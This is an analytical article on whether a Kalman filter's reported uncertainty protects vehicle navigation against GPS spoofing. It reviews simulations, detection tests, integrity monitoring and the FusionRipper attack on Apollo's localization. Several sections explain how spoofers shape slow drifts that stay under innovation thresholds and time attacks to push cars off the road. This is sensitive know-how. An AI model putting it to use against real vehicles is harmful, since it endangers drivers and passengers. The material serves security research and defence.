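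To measure how much position errors change $\mathbf{F}$, Liu and colleagues added an error of 5 km in each of the three dimensions at one moment of a simulated flight and recalculated $\mathbf{F}$ for a step of a hundredth of a second. The largest change in any element was 2.19%, and most elements changed far less or not at all. Position affects $\mathbf{F}$ mainly through the shape and rotation of the Earth, and 5 km is small compared with the Earth's radius. An error of one lane in a car's estimated position would change $\mathbf{F}$ far less. But the calculation covers only position errors, and spoofing can also disturb the estimated orientation, which $\mathbf{F}$ depends on too.

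Their full simulations include both effects. An aircraft with high-grade inertial sensors and a single-frequency GPS receiver flies for 1,100 seconds near Xi'an, China. For the last 300 seconds, the GPS measurements follow a false route that gradually moves away in longitude. The position error reached 90 m in one run and about 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) in another. In both runs, the error bounds that the filter calculated from $\mathbf{P}$ were the same as in the unspoofed flight, but the true error grew far beyond them.

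Liu and colleagues also compared all 15 reported standard deviations at the end of the larger attack with those from the unspoofed flight. None differed by more than 0.35%. The standard deviation for longitude, the coordinate under attack, differed by 0.002%, or about a hundredth of a millimetre.

The attacks also corrupted the filter's calibration of its inertial sensors. In one run, the filter estimated that a gyroscope was drifting by more than 0.3° per hour, when its specification was 0.01°. Such errors remain after the false signals stop. When the simulation disconnected GPS 25 seconds after an attack began, the horizontal error of the inertial solution still grew to about 150 m. Restarting the calculation from data recorded 50 seconds earlier, before the attack had affected the calibration, reduced that to about 90 m. A designer who plans to fall back on inertial sensors after an alarm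 therefore cannot assume that they are still well calibrated, and the reported uncertainty of the calibration does not reveal the error.

Integrity monitoring is meant to raise an alarm when the position may be unsafe to use. Two algorithms common in civil aviation, Honeywell's HIGH and a method called AIME, use $\mathbf{P}$ to calculate a bound on the horizontal position error, called the horizontal protection level. If false signals go unnoticed, that bound is unreliable and the integrity risk (the probability that the error exceeds a safe limit without an alarm) may be higher than assumed. Liu and colleagues recommend that designers reconsider any integrity method that relies on $\mathbf{P}$, and suggest monitoring the innovations and the estimated inertial sensor errors instead.

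The simulations convincingly show that $\mathbf{P}$ does not depend on the readings. They use an aircraft, but this independence comes from the filter equations, so it applies to cars as well. They are weaker evidence about a real attack, because Liu and colleagues deliberately kept $\mathbf{Q}$, $\mathbf{R}$, $\mathbf{H}$ and the starting conditions the same in the spoofed and unspoofed runs. They also fed false measurements straight into the navigation software, so no receiver had to lock on to a false signal. In a real attack, that step can fail. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey, explains that false signals too weak to capture a receiver cleanly act as extra noise, much like jamming, and that the resulting estimate may be biased and have a higher covariance. $\mathbf{P}$ could then rise, but only if the extra noise reaches the filter, for example as a larger $\mathbf{R}$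 from the receiver.

### Overconfidence without an attacker

Engineers encountered overconfident filters decades before GPS spoofing became a practical concern. Jazwinski (1969), in *Adaptive filtering*, proposed a remedy for divergence, a failure seen when engineers first used Kalman filters to calculate spacecraft orbits. Anderson and Moore define divergence as occurring when the covariance the filter reports remains bounded while the actual error becomes very large in comparison or grows without limit.

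They give an example simple enough to check by hand. An engineer designs a filter for a quantity that never changes, so $Q$ is zero. Each reading has a variance of 1. The filter in effect averages its readings, so its reported variance falls roughly as one divided by the number of readings. If the quantity actually wanders at random, with a variance of 1 per step, the average lags further and further behind it, and the true error variance grows in proportion to the number of readings. After a hundred readings, the filter reports a standard deviation of about 0.1, while its typical error is about 6.

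The gain in this example shrinks toward zero, so new readings have less and less effect. Anderson and Moore describe such a filter as having "learned the wrong state". They associate divergence with low or zero $Q$, with models that are not stable, and with biases that the model leaves out. A spoofed offset is such a bias. The filter equations do not distinguish an offset that an attacker introduces from one caused by a badly surveyed map or a misaligned antenna.

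A theorem supports choosing pessimistic noise settings, but it covers only errors in the amount of noise, not an unmodelled offset. Under the theorem, the reported covariance is an upper bound on the actual error if the model's only mistakes are in $Q$, $R$ and the starting variance, and the designer has set all three at least as high as their true values. Anderson and Moore also report a weaker result for biases. If the filter is sufficiently stable and the bias is bounded, the actual error is bounded too, but that bound may be far from $P$. In the earlier example, the error never exceeds the 0.4 m offset but does exceed the reported 0.09 m.

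Raising the assumed process noise $Q$ is the simplest treatment for divergence, because it keeps the gain from falling too low. *Divergence of the Kalman filter* (Fitzgerald, 1971) showed that mean squared errors can grow without bound under certain conditions, and that raising $Q$ may or may not correct this. A higher $Q$ also has a drawback under spoofing, because the larger gain gives more weight to false readings.

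### Filters that adjust their own uncertainty

The best reply to the critics is that $Q$ and $R$ need not be fixed. Anderson and Moore point out that if either depends on earlier measurements, nobody can compute $P$ in advance. Adaptive filters create this dependence by comparing the size of recent innovations with the size predicted, and raising $R$ or $Q$ when the innovations are too large.

The usual calculation is short. If the model is right, the average squared innovation should equal $P + R$, so a filter can estimate $R$ from a window of recent readings:

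$$\hat{R} = \overline{\nu^2} - P$$

*Adaptive Adjustment of Noise Covariance in Kalman Filter for Dynamic State Estimation* (2017) gives the matrix form of this formula and points out that the subtraction can produce a negative variance, which is impossible. Its method uses the gap between the measurement and the corrected estimate, and adds the filter's variance instead of subtracting it. It also replaces the window with a running average. Giving more weight to the past makes $R$ steadier but slower to adjust to a change.

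There are good reasons for a filter to adapt its noise covariances to ordinary GPS errors. *Autonomous Driving Vehicles Using Adaptive Learning Method for Data Fusion* (2022) describes a vehicle filter that estimates the GPS variance from a sliding window, because satellite geometry, the atmosphere, reflections and obstructions change the error from place to place. Mohamed (1999), in *Optimizing the Estimation Procedure in INS/GPS Integration for Kinematic Applications*, adapted $Q$, $R$ or both in a filter for GPS and inertial sensors. He reported a 20% improvement in estimated orientation in normal flight, and 10–15% for an airborne system that measures gravity. Those gains came with genuine signals, so they show that adaptation improves accuracy, but not that it helps a filter resist an attacker.

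An adaptive filter would respond to the constant offset in the earlier example, but only temporarily. Over the first ten false readings, the average squared innovation would rise from 0.05 to about 0.094 m², and the estimate of $R$ would roughly double, from 0.04 to 0.084 m². A filter that settled at that value would have a gain of 0.14 instead of 0.2, so each false reading would move the estimate less. It would report a standard deviation of 11 cm instead of 9 cm, but the actual error would be about 36 cm. Over the next ten readings, the innovations would be close to normal again, so $R$ and $P$ would fall back to their old values while the bias remained at nearly 0.4 m.

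The result is worse if the filter adjusts $Q$. Large innovations can mean that the readings are noisy or that the vehicle is moving in ways the motion model does not predict, and the innovations alone are often not enough to tell which. *Adaptive Kalman-Informed Transformer* (2024), which adds a neural network to an adaptive filter, adjusts $Q$ but not $R$. If the example filter accounted for the whole increase by raising $Q$, it would report a standard deviation of 15 cm, a clearer response than the 11 cm above. But its gain would rise to 0.57, so each update would move the estimate more than halfway to the false position. $P$ can therefore rise while the filter becomes easier to mislead.

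Multi-sensor fusion adds a further difficulty, because the filter has to adjust $R$ for the right sensor. Once spoofed GPS dominates the estimate, the unspoofed LiDAR positions have the large innovations. A filter that adapted $R$ separately for each sensor would then give LiDAR less weight and speed up the take-over.

Adaptation fails altogether against an error that keeps the innovations at their usual size. The average innovation is $o - b$, the distance from the false position to the estimate, which does not depend on the true position. If the false position moves slowly enough, the estimate follows it, and the gap between them stays small however far both are from the true position. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the average innovation returned toward zero as the filter settled on the false route.

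Panda derives an upper limit on the size of a drone filter's innovation from the largest estimation error and the largest disturbance to the GNSS reading. The limit is correct, but during a sustained attack the innovation stays well below it because the position error and the false offset largely cancel.

A longer window would not fix the adaptive filter. In the example, a persistent average innovation of 5 cm would raise the average squared innovation by only 5%, while an average over ten readings varies by about 45% by chance. With enough readings, the filter could measure the increase, but it would then add about 0.0025 m² to $R$ whether its position estimate was off by 10 cm or 2 m.

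## The case for uncertainty as a yardstick in attack detection

An innovation of 50 cm would be alarming in a filter that expects about 10 cm, but unremarkable in one that expects 60 cm. The filter's uncertainty $P$ helps to set that expectation. Engineers who work on navigation integrity (when a position is safe to use) therefore still need $P$, even though it cannot reflect an attack. In their view, a low $P$ makes tests on the innovations more sensitive, and it can also support a safety claim if the designer states which attacks the claim covers.

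### What a low $P$ adds to a single test

Navigation engineers call the quantity in the chi-squared gate, $\nu^2/(P+R)$, the normalized innovation squared. For genuine readings in one dimension it averages 1.

Suppose false signals suddenly shift the GPS position by 60 cm. The GPS variance is 0.04 m², as before, and the gate has its usual threshold of 3.841. The table shows how likely the gate is to reject the first false reading.

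| Filter's standard deviation | Expected standard deviation of the innovation | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 21 cm | 83% |
| 10 cm | 22 cm | 77% |
| 30 cm | 36 cm | 38% |
| 60 cm | 63 cm | 16% |

Most of the improvement comes from reducing the filter's standard deviation to 10 cm. Below that, the noise in the GPS reading accounts for nearly all of the expected innovation, and only a better receiver would improve the test much further.

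These percentages hold only if $P$ is right. If the filter reports a standard deviation of 5 cm when its errors are really about 30 cm, the gate rejects 26% of genuine readings instead of 5%.

An alarm also needs a much higher threshold than a gate. According to *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, a 2017 analysis of the chi-squared detector, false alarms are unavoidable with Gaussian noise, and the threshold determines exactly how frequent they are. It is acceptable for a gate to discard one genuine reading in twenty, but at one GPS reading a second, an alarm with the same threshold would sound three times a minute. Quartararo and Langel (2022), in *Detecting Slowly Accumulating Faults Using a Bank of Cumulative Innovations Monitors*, instead allow one false alarm in 100,000 tests, or about 0.86 a day at that rate. For the example filter with a standard deviation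 of 10 cm, the alarm threshold would then be an innovation of 99 cm, compared with 44 cm for the gate.

Even a correct alarm may have a cause other than spoofing. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* describes a method for phones that compares the distribution of innovations with and without spoofing. The paper reports that innovations also grew when satellite signals were weak or reflected, as they often are between tall buildings.

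### Adding up evidence over time

A single test does poorly against small, persistent errors. If false readings keep the average innovation at half its expected standard deviation, the gate rejects about 8% of them, barely more than the 5% of genuine readings it rejects anyway. A cumulative test adds up the normalized values:

$$q_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\nu_i^2}{P_i+R_i}, \qquad \text{or in matrix form} \qquad q_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \boldsymbol{\nu}_i^{T}\mathbf{S}_i^{-1}\boldsymbol{\nu}_i$$

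Without an attack, $q_k$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, or $kn$ if each update contains $n$ measurements. The designer uses that distribution to set a threshold that gives the chosen false alarm rate. A steady error's expected contribution grows in proportion to $k$, but the random variation in the total grows only as $\sqrt{k}$. With the same 5% false alarm rate, a cumulative test would detect the error described above about half the time after 100 readings and more than 90% of the time after 400.

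The longer the sum runs, though, the more it depends on an accurate $P$. In an example by Quartararo and Langel, the designer wants one false alarm in 10,000 tests. Few designers know their noise to within 4%, but over a long accumulation, a covariance 4% too small makes false alarms about a hundred times more common than intended. One that is 4% too large makes them about a thousand times rarer but also makes the test less sensitive to real faults.

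If a test has been adding up genuine readings for a long time before a fault begins, their random variation can hide the fault. Quartararo and Langel therefore propose a bank of tests that cover different lengths of time, from a single reading to ten minutes.

Quartararo and Langel compared this bank with a single-reading test and a test that accumulates readings indefinitely. They simulated an aircraft that combined GPS with inertial sensors and whose GPS altitude began to drift slowly after 20 minutes. With aviation-grade inertial sensors and one of the moderate drifts, the single-reading test raised an alarm in at most 19 of 100 runs at any one time, the indefinite test in 48 and the bank in all 100. The bank had detected the drift in 99% of runs after about a minute, when the false position was roughly 9 m off. With cheaper inertial sensors, the indefinite test often did worse than the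 single-reading one. For one fast drift, it raised an alarm in at most 2% of runs, compared with 100% for the single-reading test. Quartararo and Langel suggest that small errors in the noise model caused this.

Each test detected the slowest drift in at most 8% of runs, although the false position ended more than 200 m from the true one. In some cases, the chance of detection rose after the drift began, then fell because the filter had started to follow the false position. The simulation kept feeding false readings to the filter after an alarm, which a real system should not do. But a drift that never triggers an alarm would have the same effect there.

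### From a detection test to a safety claim

Aviation uses three quantities to decide whether a test is good enough. The alert limit is the largest position error that is safe for a given operation, such as 10 m in altitude for a landing aircraft. Integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds that limit without an alarm. The protection level is a distance the vehicle calculates so that the probability of the error exceeding it without an alarm should stay within the permitted risk. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit, the vehicle should not rely on the position.

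When ordinary noise is the only source of error, the protection level is a multiple of the reported standard deviation. The multiple is 5.33 for a permitted risk of one in ten million. The example filter reports a standard deviation of 8.9 cm after a GPS update, so its protection level is 48 cm. That is well below the 0.895 m at which Apollo's reference car leaves a local road.

The calculation fails once spoofing adds a bias. With the 40 cm bias from the previous section's example, the error exceeds 48 cm about one time in five instead of one in ten million.

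To cover an attack, the designer has to make assumptions about it. Suppose that GPS is the filter's only source of position, that the filter discards rejected readings and that an attack has lasted no more than three readings. Each accepted reading can shift the estimate by at most 8.8 cm, for a total of 26 cm. The filter's initial error and the inertial errors that accumulate over those three steps require a further margin of 63 cm for the same risk. The protection level is then 0.89 m, only just inside the off-road threshold. A fourth false reading raises it to 1.02 m. This claim requires both the low $P$ and the assumed limit on the attack's length, which the filter cannot check.

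### When every satellite signal is false

Many existing protection levels assume a fault in one satellite. A receiver needs four satellites to work out its three coordinates and its clock error, and any further satellites provide a check. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses this redundancy by comparing the measured distance to each satellite with the distance that the calculated position implies. If one satellite is faulty, its measurement will tend to disagree with the others. The protection level allows for the largest position error that one faulty satellite could cause without producing a noticeable disagreement.

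A spoofer who imitates every satellite can make all the signals agree on the same false position, leaving no disagreement for RAIM to detect. A patent document, *GNSS multiple satellite failure detection using solution separation measurement monitoring*, raises this problem for tests that examine innovations after an update, because spoofed measurements may be self-consistent. It also notes that solution separation, which compares positions calculated from different subsets of satellites, assumes that only one satellite is in error.

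*Extending RAIM with a Gaussian Mixture of Opportunistic Information* (2024) states that the original RAIM was not designed to secure satellite navigation. The paper's extended version compares positions from subsets of satellites with positions from ground-based wireless networks and onboard sensors. It can detect an attack when the number of subsets free of false data exceeds a threshold. If every satellite signal is false, the correct data must come from the wireless networks or onboard sensors.

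### An inertial monitor for landing aircraft

Inertial sensors are an obvious choice because they need no outside signal. In *An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position*, Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues (2017) calculated how well a cumulative innovation test would protect a Boeing 747 on its final approach. The aircraft's Kalman filter combines inertial data with the measured distances to the satellites, and the monitor raises an alarm when the test statistic $q_k$ exceeds a threshold $T_k^2$. The researchers assumed that every satellite signal is false and that the inertial sensors have only their ordinary errors.

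For an altitude error $\varepsilon_k$ and an alert limit $\ell$, the integrity risk is

$$I_k = \Pr\left(|\varepsilon_k|>\ell \ \text{ and } \ q_k<T_k^2\right) = \Pr\left(|\varepsilon_k|>\ell\right)\times\Pr\left(q_k<T_k^2\right)$$

The two probabilities multiply because, in a correctly modelled Kalman filter, the random part of the current error is independent of the innovations so far. $P$ affects both factors, since it determines how widely the altitude error varies around the bias and helps set the scale for the innovations in $q_k$.

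Tanıl and colleagues assumed that the spoofer knows the aircraft's error models exactly. For each attack length, they derived the false signals that cause the most altitude error relative to the evidence they leave in the detection test, then scaled them to maximize the integrity risk. These worst-case signals gradually corrupt the filter's calibration of the inertial sensors, which weakens later detection.

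The spoofer also has to track the aircraft, for instance with a laser, because wind gusts push it off the planned path and the autopilot climbs or descends in response to the false altitude. The inertial sensors measure these movements, so the false signals have to reproduce them or the innovations will grow. Any tracking error enters the false signals as extra noise.

The table gives the results for an alert limit of 10 m, a false alarm probability of one in a million and two satellite updates a second. The figure for the longest attacks comes from a conference paper by the same four researchers, *Kalman Filter-based INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers*.

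| Spoofer's tracking error | Length of attack | Integrity risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 135 s | Below $10^{-7}$ |
| None | 140 s | $5.9\times10^{-6}$ |
| None | Up to 210 s | Rises as high as 1 |
| Standard deviation above 4 mm | All lengths simulated | Below $10^{-9}$ |

Tanıl and colleagues describe $10^{-9}$ as the most stringent requirement in aviation. Against an attacker with perfect tracking, the monitor misses that target by a factor of almost 6,000 after 140 seconds, and given enough time the attacker defeats it. But a tracking error of a few millimetres is enough to reverse the result, because the cumulative test adds up the error's effect over hundreds of updates. Tanıl and colleagues think no existing combination of lasers, radar and cameras could realistically track accurately enough to avoid this.

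The result is strong evidence that $P$ can help detect an attack, but it depends on the simulation's assumptions. The monitor starts adding up innovations when the attack begins. Tanıl and colleagues found a lower risk when the attack began after the monitor started, but they acknowledge that their figures may be too optimistic if it began before. They averaged the risk over only 20 samples of tracking error. They also modelled that error as white noise, which is independent from one moment to the next, but slowly changing errors take longer to detect. They think smoothing the tracking data could also hurt the spoofer, because it makes the false signals lag behind the aircraft's movements.

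A car poses a harder problem in some respects. Its alert limit on a local road would be under 0.9 m instead of the aircraft's 10 m, and its inertial sensors are usually much worse. The simulated aircraft also uses the carrier phase of the satellite signals, a measurement with errors of about 1 cm. An article in GPS World describes an innovation-based spoofing test for ground vehicles that uses carrier phase too.

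The example filter's expected innovation variance is 0.05 m², mostly from GPS noise with a standard deviation of 20 cm. A spoofer who tracks the car with an error of 10 cm would raise the variance by only about a fifth. A cumulative test with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would need roughly 800 readings to have a 50% chance of detecting the attack. If the filter and the satellite measurement each had a standard deviation of 2 cm, the same tracking error would make the variance more than 13 times too large, and a few readings would usually be enough. A low $P$ therefore makes the test sensitive only if the sensor's $R$ is also low.

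### Errors that stay below the threshold

Control theorists have studied what an attacker can do by altering sensor readings without triggering a detector, a problem they call false-data injection. In *False data injection attacks in control systems*, Mo and Sinopoli (2010) consider a linear system with Gaussian noise, a Kalman filter, an automatic controller and a failure detector, where the attacker controls some of the sensors. They give a necessary and sufficient condition under which the attacker can destabilize the system without being detected. Mo says on a web page for the paper that one of the proofs is wrong but the theorem is correct, and links to a new proof sketch.

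Later work describes the danger in terms of the set of errors that an attacker can cause without being detected. *Integrity Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* characterizes that set for a Kalman filter with a chi-squared detector, as a measure of the system's resilience. *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) says the critical question is whether the set is bounded. The set can be unbounded, since *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* (2016) cites conditions under which the estimation error grows to infinity while the innovations remain bounded. It mentions GPS spoofing of ground vehicles and drones as an example of undetected deviation.

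The one-dimensional filter with GPS as its only source of position is a simple case. The gate limits the drift to 8.8 cm per reading but does not limit the total distance.

A cumulative test lowers the speed limit on the drift but doesn't cap the distance either. Suppose the test covers the whole attack and the attacker keeps the test's total within a fixed number of standard deviations of normal. The drift's speed then has to fall with the fourth root of the number of readings. If the attack lasts for 100 times as many readings, the drift must be about 3.2 times slower, but it covers about 32 times the distance. A test that adds up the innovations with their signs does better, because random errors partly cancel while a steady drift does not. With that test, the same increase in readings would force the drift to be ten times slower, but it would still go ten times as far.

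An attacker with enough control over the readings could avoid even these tests. *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems* (2018) explains that if the false innovations have the same distribution as genuine ones, the chi-squared detector raises alarms no more often than usual. A cumulative test on the same innovations would do no better, but low uncertainty would still slow the resulting drift.

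### When a drone's filter accepts false positions

Panda (November 2026) examines when false satellite positions remain statistically admissible to a drone's filter, meaning that their normalized innovation squared stays within the threshold. The filter combines satellite positions with accelerometer data, and the analysis does not require a full model of how the drone flies. It assumes limits on the drone's acceleration, the accelerometer error, the Kalman gain and the total disturbance to each satellite reading. It also assumes that each complete cycle of prediction and correction shrinks the previous error by at least a fixed proportion.

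Under these assumptions, the estimation error stays bounded in the long run. For a one-dimensional filter with one prediction per reading, the bound simplifies to

$$|e| \le \bar{d} + \frac{1-K}{K}\,\bar{w}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the largest disturbance to a satellite reading and $\bar{w}$ is the largest error added by one prediction. With a gain of 0.2, the bound is $\bar{d} + 4\bar{w}$. Inertial errors aside, the estimate can be no further from the truth than the false position is. The total is bounded only because the analysis limits how far the attacker may move the false position, and a real attacker need not respect that limit. The assumption about shrinking errors is also stricter than ordinary stability, and a filter with a small gain can be stable without meeting it.

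Panda then proves that false positions can be admissible and harmful. The proof assumes that ordinary innovations lie strictly inside the threshold, that the filter and the drone's learned navigation policy respond smoothly to small changes, and that a small change in the satellite position affects the expected success of the flight. Under these conditions, some small false offset worsens the expected outcome while the detection rate stays within its permitted limit. The theorem does not establish how large the harm can be.

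Most of the attacked missions failed in the simulations described earlier, which suggests that the harm from spoofing can be severe. Panda tested four detectors on the innovations, including a single-reading chi-squared test and a cumulative test. It measured their performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen spoofed stretch of data than to an unspoofed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC was close to 1.0 for conventional oscillating attacks, but between 0.50 and 0.56 for the attacks that Panda's search had selected to be harmful and hard to detect. Detectors that examined the drone's estimated motion instead did little better, raising alarms in about 10–20% of flights.

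These results don't necessarily contradict the success of Tanıl and colleagues' monitor, because the two studies assume different attackers. Panda adds a false offset directly to the drone's actual satellite measurement, which is equivalent to tracking the drone perfectly. The aircraft monitor also eventually fails when the attacker's tracking is perfect. The drone simulation doesn't show how well the same attacks would work for a spoofer who had to track the drone from outside, with unavoidable errors.

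Neither vehicle has a second source of absolute position, as a car with a LiDAR locator does. Unspoofed LiDAR positions can limit both the total error and how fast it grows, as long as the filter keeps accepting them.

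## How the most confident drives fared under attack

An attacker can sometimes make the filter stop accepting LiDAR positions, and Shen and colleagues built an attack called FusionRipper to exploit this. They tested it mostly on recorded drives they picked because Apollo's filter reported especially low uncertainty on them, so their study is the most direct test so far of whether a confident filter is hard to mislead.

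### How spoofed GPS takes over the filter

The take-over effect begins when the filter's uncertainty $P$ is high. A false GPS reading can then pull the estimate so far that the gate rejects the next LiDAR position, even though that position is correct. Without LiDAR to pull the estimate back, the next false reading moves it even farther from the LiDAR positions.

In the earlier example, the filter had a standard deviation of 60 cm, and a single false reading made it reject LiDAR. The table shows how that attack continues when every false reading is as far off as the gate allows.

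| False readings so far | Error in the estimate | Reported standard deviation | Largest gap at which the filter accepts LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 m | 19 cm | 42 cm |
| 2 | 1.38 m | 14 cm | 34 cm |
| 3 | 1.55 m | 12 cm | 30 cm |

The reported uncertainty falls as the error rises, because the filter treats each accepted reading as genuine. The falling $P$ also narrows the gate, so the filter rejects LiDAR readings more readily. $P$ is therefore high just before a take-over and low again soon afterwards, and a low value is no evidence that a take-over hasn't already happened. Later work treats the spoofed signal's dominance in the filter as the crucial step, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, lists it as the condition under which a spoofed position leads to a car leaving the road. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection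 for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) cites FusionRipper as evidence that a filter's internal consistency may not be enough to show that satellite positions are sound.

In this simple filter, each new shift is smaller than the last, whereas Shen and colleagues describe the growth in Apollo's filter as exponential. The two probably differ because false positions also corrupt the sideways velocity in Apollo's estimate. Equal corrections to the velocity would make the error grow roughly with the square of the time. Shen and colleagues fitted their curves to only ten readings at a time, too few to distinguish quadratic from exponential growth reliably. In either case, the error has no natural limit once the filter stops accepting LiDAR, because the vehicle then behaves as if it had only GPS and inertial sensors.

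### An attack that waits for the right moment

Someone outside the car cannot read $P$. But a sideways error in the estimate makes the car drift visibly from the centre of its lane, and FusionRipper uses that drift as a signal.

Shen and colleagues assume that the attacker follows the target in a vehicle with similar sensors, tracks the target's position in real time, and controls the position the target's GPS receiver reports. They also assume that the false readings have about the same variance $R$ as genuine ones. The attacker first applies a constant false offset and watches the car. A filter that gives GPS little weight hardly responds. If the car drifts noticeably, the filter is probably giving GPS a lot of weight, and the attacker starts a second stage, increasing the offset rapidly.

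To measure how much the waiting contributes, Shen and colleagues removed one stage at a time and repeated the attack on the Apollo drive, the Sunnyvale recording from their worst-case search. They also tried false positions chosen at random. An attack could last two minutes and could begin at any GPS reading that left enough time. The success rate is the share of starting points from which the error reached the required size.

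| Attack on the Apollo drive | Car leaves the road | Car enters the opposite lane |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| First stage only | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Second stage only | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Random false positions | 3.7% | 0.2% |

The low figures partly support the idea that a confident filter is harder to spoof. An attacker who escalated immediately failed against Apollo's filter from about nine in ten starting points, even with the best settings for that method. But the full attack, which first waited for the filter to become vulnerable, took an average of only 29 seconds to push the car off the road and 33 seconds to put it in the opposite lane, so the wait was usually short.

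The first stage detects that the filter is responding to false GPS positions. High $P$ can cause that response, but so can a high LiDAR variance and possibly the vehicle's motion. So even if an attack succeeds, $P$ may not have been high when the second stage began.

### How the researchers chose the drives

The Apollo recording is short, and it was the only one of the eight Apollo released that had all the sensor data in a format its filter could use. Shen and colleagues therefore also used KAIST Complex Urban, a public collection of recorded drives from the South Korean university KAIST. Twenty of its drives had complete sensor data and began with the car standing still, which Apollo's filter needs for stable output. Eighteen were on local roads and two on highways.

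Shen and colleagues ran the filter on all twenty drives, 18 local and two highway, and ranked them by average $P$. The local averages ranged from 0.0032 to 33.3712, a factor of about 10,000. The team attacked the three local drives with the lowest averages (0.0032, 0.0080 and 0.0111) and both highway drives (0.0027 and 0.0028). The published table gives no unit. If the values are position variances in square metres, the averages for the five attacked drives correspond to standard deviations of about 5 to 11 cm, and the highest local average corresponds to almost 6 m.

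The researchers chose these drives to test whether FusionRipper would work even where they expected low uncertainty to make the attack hardest. They reasoned that if it succeeded on these drives, it would do at least as well on the rest.

The KAIST dataset doesn't include the detailed map that Apollo's LiDAR locator needs, so Shen and colleagues replaced the locator with an idealized one that always reported the car's true position from the dataset. They fixed its variance at the median from the Apollo drive. They argue that this too makes the attack harder, since a real locator is sometimes wrong or reports high uncertainty. That is plausible, but a real locator would also sometimes report unusually low uncertainty and pull the estimate back more strongly, which a constant variance prevents. The test was therefore probably harder than normal for the attacker, but not necessarily the hardest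 possible.

The highest average variances are puzzling given the idealized locator. In a Kalman filter, the position variance immediately after a LiDAR update cannot exceed the variance of the LiDAR position. If the runs used for the ranking also had the idealized locator, an average of 33 m² would mean that the filter accepted no LiDAR updates for long stretches. The filter may therefore have partly broken down on some of the drives at the bottom of the ranking. Attacking those drives would have been a poor test of the effect of an ordinary loss of confidence.

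### Success rates and the order of confidence

The table lists the drives by average $P$ and gives the attack's success rates when it has two minutes and uses the best settings for each drive. The required errors are those from the first section, so a car has to deviate farther on a highway than on a local road.

| Drive | Average $P$ | Car leaves the road | Car enters the opposite lane |
|---|---|---|---|
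| KAIST highway 17 | 0.0027 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| KAIST highway 06 | 0.0028 | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| KAIST local 08 | 0.0032 | 100% | 93.8% |
| KAIST local 31 | 0.0080 | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| KAIST local 07 | 0.0111 | 98.9% | 91.1% |
| Apollo, local | Not given | 98.0% | 97.0% |

The attack succeeded from at least 97% of starting points when the goal was to make the car leave the road, and from at least 91% when the goal was to make it enter the opposite lane. (The paper's abstract gives the second minimum as 91.3%, but its detailed results give 91.1%.) When Shen and colleagues required an error of 10 m, far more than either goal needs, the average success rate was still above 91%. In these tests, a low average $P$ did not protect a car from an attacker who had two minutes.

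It is less clear whether lower average uncertainty made the attack harder. Shen and colleagues write that the attack generally succeeded least often on local drive 08 and highway drive 17, the most confident drives in their categories, especially when the required error was large. They take this as confirmation that confident drives are the hardest to attack.

The two-minute results for the local drives don't support the claim that lower uncertainty makes a drive harder to attack. The most confident of the three was the easiest to push off the road, with a 100% success rate, and the least confident was the hardest. The drive in the middle of the ranking was the easiest to push into the opposite lane. The two highway drives do follow the predicted order, but their average uncertainties differ by only about 4%, which is too little to explain the result. The claim may hold better for shorter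 attacks, which it also covers. In 30-second attacks, the average success rate across all six drives was above 75% for both goals, which left more room for drives to differ.

The differences in the table are too small to support ranking the drives in either direction. GPS readings arrive once a second, and Shen and colleagues cut the longer drives to five minutes, so a drive has roughly 180 starting points for a two-minute attack. Each starting point accounts for about 0.6 percentage points, so the gap between 99.4% and 98.9% is a single starting point. The largest gap between local drives, 98.3% against 91.1%, is about 13 starting points. Those could all come from one stretch of road, because attacks that start a second apart share nearly all of their two minutes, and only two non-overlapping attacks fit into a five-minute drive.

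A larger problem is that Shen and colleagues selected only confident drives, so their experiment can't measure the effect of confidence. The five KAIST drives differ in average $P$ by a factor of about four, and the drives left out extend the range by a factor of thousands. If the attack had succeeded on all the uncertain drives within five seconds, the conclusion would be that confidence delays the attack. If it had taken half a minute there too, average confidence would appear to make little difference.

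### A low average can hide brief uncertainty

The attack needs only one brief period of high uncertainty, and a low average over the drive does not rule one out. Suppose a filter's standard deviation is 5 cm for nearly all of a five-minute drive but rises to 30 cm for 19 seconds. The average variance is then 0.0080 m², the same as for the second of the three local drives. A filter that stayed at 8.9 cm throughout would have the same average without any such rise.

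In the earlier one-dimensional example, a single worst-case false reading made the filter reject LiDAR if the standard deviation beforehand was above about 24 cm. The 19 seconds at 30 cm would give an attacker 19 such opportunities. Even the lowest local average, 0.0032, is consistent with more than two seconds at 30 cm if the standard deviation is 5 cm for the rest of the drive.

An attacker who can wait is therefore interested in the peaks of $P$, and a designer using $P$ to measure resistance would have to look at them too. The average is the wrong statistic even if the confidence argument is entirely correct. FusionRipper's success on drives with a low average $P$ is compatible with the claim that a filter is hard to move while its $P$ is low. The failures of the single-stage attacks suggest that this claim is at least partly right.

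But peaks of $P$ may not explain the successes on the KAIST drives. Shen and colleagues' evidence that unconfident periods enable take-overs is the factor analysis described earlier, which used only the Apollo drive. They did not publish how $P$ varied during each KAIST drive or compare it with when the attack succeeded.

There is also reason for doubt, because the same filter did far worse on the KAIST drives than in the earlier synthetic test. The idealized locator supplied exact LiDAR positions with a constant variance, as in the synthetic test, where the error never exceeded 0.076 m, yet the filter usually ended up metres off. The KAIST tests had no LiDAR matching errors or swings in LiDAR variance, so neither can be the cause.

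The KAIST drives still differed in having real inertial measurements, with real turns and changes of speed, and real GPS readings before each attack. The dataset's reference positions may also have disagreed slightly with the other sensors, for instance in their timing, and the attacks could last twelve times as long. Any of these differences might have created weak moments, some with a raised $P$ and some perhaps without. The published results do not separate their effects, so the explanation that works for the Apollo drive is only an inference for the other five.

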